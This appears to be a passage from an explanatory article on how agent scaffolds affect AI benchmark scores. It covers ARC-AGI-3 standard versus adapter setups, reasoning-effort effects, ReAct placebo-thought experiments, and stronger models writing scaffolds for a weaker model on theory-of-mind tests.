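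Familiarity may also explain part of the gap. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are given to the model as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning although the prompt didn't include the colour for each number. The model had probably seen many such puzzles in training, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 games were new in March. Later models may have trained on similar games, which would raise their scores.

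### What the standard setup throws away

GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company traces much of the trouble to ARC Prize's scaffold, which was deliberately simple. A turn went roughly like this:

1. The scaffold shows the model the current grid and a record of its earlier moves, with any brief notes it wrote alongside them.
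2. The model reasons in private, then writes an action and perhaps another note.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and discards the private reasoning.
4. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the scaffold drops the oldest messages.

Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record has room for only about 43 grids. A model could work out what a switch does, fail to write it down, and have to work it out again on the next move. After a few dozen more moves, the record would no longer contain the evidence it needs to do that.

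OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the context. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With both changes, the model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. This is a good reason only if the shared setup treats all models alike. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

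ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. In its Standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
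|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The figures for the last two models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest standard score, 81.2%, so its 97.7% in ARC Prize's general list is probably an adapter result. The ranking of the models depends on the setup. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard setup and trails it by 2 with an adapter.

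### Better models or better memory?

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to a popular comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, which changes both the model and the scaffold. The effects of the two changes can be separated, at least roughly.

The better model contributed more than the scaffold, whichever is changed first. In the standard setup, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra added 54.9 points, and giving GPT-6 Astra the adapter then added another 37.2. In the other order, OpenAI's settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, bringing it to 38.3%. Even if it had scored the same on the semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its ranking, changing the model would still have to account for the remaining 61.6 points. The headline therefore goes too far if it means the improvement came mainly from the scaffold.

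How much the scaffold helps also depends on the model. A very weak model gains little from retaining its reasoning if the reasoning is wrong, and a model that already scores 81% can gain at most 19 points. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the ceiling with the adapter, so the smaller difference for GPT-6.2 Astra is not evidence that newer models depend less on their scaffolds.

The standard setup has also changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Later, around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize changed the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new prompt may account for some of the rise in scores since March, but probably not much, because Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5% and the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol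 to GPT-6 Astra came after the change.

The adapter score is the more useful forecast for a company that wants to use GPT-6 Astra, because the company will normally run the model with its memory intact. ARC Prize argues that a truly general intelligence should manage with the standard setup, where deciding what to write down is part of the task. But the standard score is hard to interpret when tracing reasoning weaknesses, because a model can score poorly either by failing to infer the rules or by failing to record them.

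### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large 2025 study of agents, found that raising this setting lowered accuracy in most comparisons. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra were very different.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
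| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, the model loses its reasoning after every move and has to reconstruct the game each time. More reasoning effort makes it more likely to succeed at this, and every increase from low effort upwards raised the score, for a total gain of 45 points. Effort made almost no difference with the adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves so that it can work out the game once.

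In the standard setup, the model did worse at low effort than with effort set to none. Perhaps with no private reasoning it works things out in its visible notes, which the scaffold keeps, while at low effort it does the same work in private reasoning, which the scaffold erases. The adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with effort set to none (first row), when the model should have little or no private reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit at that setting must therefore come from compaction, or from some other difference in how the two setups present the history.

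More reasoning also lowered the cost of the standard run, from about $50,000 with no reasoning effort to $26,000 at the maximum, presumably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it.

Other 2026 results also favour more effort, though the gains are smaller. Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at maximum, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). These results cover two model families on one series of benchmarks, so they don't refute the older finding, which covered other kinds of work. They do show that the older finding is not a general rule for current models, and that the effect of effort can depend on the scaffold.

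### Giving the agent a computer

A scaffold can also provide tools. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a setup with a sandbox where the model could run its own code. In the maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, fight the guards, predict the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. This resembles using code to track puzzle states, except that the model had to discover the rules before it could program them. Simulated moves don't count as actions, so a model with a correct program of the game can search for a short solution without lowering its score.

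GPT-6 Astra did something similar without a sandbox. Its notes in the standard setup listed objects, coordinates and planned moves in its own shorthand. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded two planned changes to a puzzle's coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models write notes like these, but less precisely.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a scaffold built around an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for competitions that barred internet access and limited hardware. In ARC-AGI-3's games, each agent tests its ideas about the rules with short series of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the context fills up. The system scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached at most 5.8% in ARC Prize's own list. On ARC-AGI-2,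 where separate agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, Frieder's system scored 87.2%.

These scores don't isolate the scaffold's effect, because one of Frieder's selected submissions in each competition used a version of the model further trained by reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the results to a combination of design, inference and training choices rather than any single component. Still, recording which ideas have been ruled out would plausibly help. GX-Chen and colleagues' scaffold for the blicket machines, which kept a list of remaining explanations, had a similar effect.

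Custom scaffolds can also fail to transfer. In ARC Prize's early tests, a scaffold that outside researchers developed on a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize therefore excludes scaffolds prepared for the benchmark from its main ranking, arguing that scores achieved with them partly reflect the ingenuity of the people who built them.

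### Thoughts without content

Preserving a model's reasoning evidently helped in ARC-AGI-3, but in earlier experiments on ReAct, the content of the thoughts hardly mattered for some models. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) tested this in ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores by typing commands such as "go to cabinet 1".

The original ReAct prompt for ALFWorld shows the model two solved examples of the same type of chore before giving it a new one. If the new task is to put a soap bottle in the toilet, an example might put a spray bottle there. The examples include thoughts, such as a reminder to pick up the bottle after finding it. Bhambri and colleagues changed the examples in several ways:

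- They removed the thoughts.
- They moved all the thoughts to the beginning, as a single plan.
- They replaced the thoughts with a placebo: "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step."
- They replaced the names of objects and places with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet".
- They took both examples from a different type of chore.

The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

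| Model | ReAct | No thoughts | Thoughts at start | Placebo | Synonyms | Different chore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 34% | 47% | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 51% | 44% | 62% | 41% | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 27% | 70% | 40% | 37% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Opus (early version) | 57% | 43% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 7% |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct's success comes from the similarity between the examples and the task, and that the reasoning contributes little. The placebo result supports this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose scores did not fall, but not for Claude Opus, which lost 27 points. Each score for GPT-4 and Claude Opus comes from only 60 tasks and has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, but Claude's drop is too large to dismiss as chance.

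The placebo did not change the actions in the examples, so a model could still copy a working sequence and change the name of the object. Examples with mistakes helped GPT-4 more than examples with good thoughts. GPT-4 completed 60% of the tasks when the examples included two failed commands and the reply "Nothing happens".

Every model performed far worse when its examples showed a different chore from the one it had to do. Part of the reason may be that models also learn the commands from the examples, so a model that has only seen objects being moved may not know the exact wording for heating one. This can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed one object being moved and the task was to move two, which only requires repeating the same procedure with the same commands.

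The synonyms had much less consistent effects. They reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's score almost to zero but lowered GPT-3.5 Instruct's by only 3 points, well within the margin of error. Bhambri and colleagues also tested the models in an online shop, but none succeeded in more than 9% of tasks under any condition, which is too few for the differences to mean much.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length. Each ARC-AGI-3 game is also new and comes without examples, so an agent has nothing to copy. A placebo thought may be harmless when the prompt already contains a working sequence of actions, but it would be useless to an agent that has to remember which rule it has just rejected. Instructions can still help newer models. The Revisit tool, for example, helped Qwen3-235B search for missing facts.

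### Scaffolds written by stronger models

A strong model can design a good scaffold for a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 write scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini. The tasks were 3,900 static questions from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. A typical question describes people moving objects between rooms and asks where one of them thinks an object is.

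The stronger model, called the builder, received 195 questions with their answers. It wrote a scaffold, ran GPT-5.4 mini in it, studied the mistakes and revised the scaffold, usually about five times. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set.

Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 49% across the four tests. The 57 scaffolds raised this to 76% on average, and the best, by GPT-5.5, reached 91%. On average, the eight strongest scaffolds corrected 83% of the model's errors and made 7% of its correct answers wrong. The best single run corrected 1,717 answers (roughly 88%) and made 105 wrong (roughly 5%).

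The experiment also compared scaffolds for the builders, which were agents themselves. Each builder worked in Cursor, an independent coding tool, and most also worked in their own maker's tool, Claude Code or Codex. Switching from Cursor to the maker's tool changed the quality of the result by only 1.3 points on average. Quality varied far more between builders, with averages ranging from 56% for Grok-0.1 to 88% for GPT-5.5. As in the laboratory experiments, scaffolds that provide much the same things produced similar results, while the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup did not provide something the model needed.

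Claude Opus 4.7 wrote better scaffolds when it reasoned more. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 71% with the scaffolds Opus wrote at low effort and 86% with those it wrote at the highest effort. This is another 2026 result that goes against the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's finding. Running more tests on the sample questions made little difference.

### Which errors remained

With the eight strongest scaffolds, the remaining errors were concentrated in a few types of question. One of the tests, Hi-ToM, asks about nested beliefs. A question of order 0 asks where an object is, order 1 asks where Anna thinks it is, and order 2 asks where Ben thinks Anna thinks it is. Accuracy was 99.9% at order 0, 81% at order 1 and 70% at order 4. It was also lower on stories in which characters deceive one another (77%) than on the rest (83%).

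The model also had difficulty inferring goals from actions. For example, if someone opens the fridge, looks inside and walks on, the model has to judge which object the person is probably looking for. Accuracy on the hardest of these questions was 68%, even though there were only two possible answers. Accuracy stayed at 88% on questions about what one person believes another is trying to do, compared with 98.5% on simpler questions about beliefs in the same test.

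Qian and colleagues note that the top scaffolds together repaired 97% of the original errors, and suggest that combining them could remove some of the remaining errors. This is optimistic, because if a question has two possible answers and several scaffolds guess at random, at least one will usually be right. A combined system would still need a way to choose the right answer.

The scaffolds almost completely solved BigToM, but this result is also somewhat suspect. BigToM's questions have two possible answers, and GPT-5.4 mini got 50% right without a scaffold. The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash got 49%, although it scored 98% on a test with more complicated social situations. A model that understands those situations should do better than chance on BigToM, so the simple prompt may have led to misread questions or unusable answers. All 57 scaffolds enforced the answer format, so some of the "reasoning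 errors" they fixed may have been formatting problems.

Scaffolds could also introduce errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash's overall score rose from 76% to 87% with scaffolds, but almost all of that gain came from BigToM. The model did worse with a scaffold than without one in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test, and its average on Hi-ToM fell from 82% to 77%. A rule that helps a weak model can override a stronger model's correct answer.

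### Where the reasoning happens

The builders often improved GPT-5.4 mini's results by using ordinary code to answer questions instead of the model. Many scaffolds contained programs that read a story, tracked who had seen what, and worked out the answer. In 18 runs with records of how each answer was produced, scaffolds that answered more questions by code or fixed rules were generally more accurate (a correlation of 0.72). The best scaffold built by GPT-5.5 answered 86% of the questions this way. One built by Claude Opus 4.7 answered all of them this way and scored 88%, so it would have scored the same without GPT-5.4 mini.

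In that run, Opus 4.7 did the theory-of-mind reasoning while it wrote the program, with the help of 195 answered questions, and the program then applied the result thousands of times. It would therefore be misleading to say that GPT-5.4 mini had become better at theory of mind. Qian and colleagues describe this as transferring capability from a strong model to a weak one, but for the questions answered by code, it is closer to replacing the weak model.

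Swapping the model while keeping the scaffold helps show how much a score depends on the model. The Provider Adapter contains no solution to any game, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public set with similar settings, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score must depend heavily on its own reasoning. MAKER supplied the method but left each move to the model, so it left more to the model than the all-code scaffold did and less than the adapter did.

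The distinction matters for predicting what an agent will do outside its test. A program that answers questions about moved objects depends on stories with a familiar structure. An office agent might instead have to realise that a colleague hasn't seen the latest version of a document. The facts may be scattered across emails, and nobody will have labelled the situation as a question about beliefs. The program would probably never run, so the agent would have to rely on GPT-5.4 mini's own judgement, with whatever weaknesses the static test had found.

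GPT-5.4 mini could, however, supply some of the missing reasoning itself. When Qian and colleagues had it build the scaffolds without help from a stronger model, its average rose from 49% with a bare prompt to 71% in Cursor and 66% in Codex. As the builder, it could study its mistakes, write a general procedure and test it, but it also had answered examples, which gave it information it lacked in the original test.
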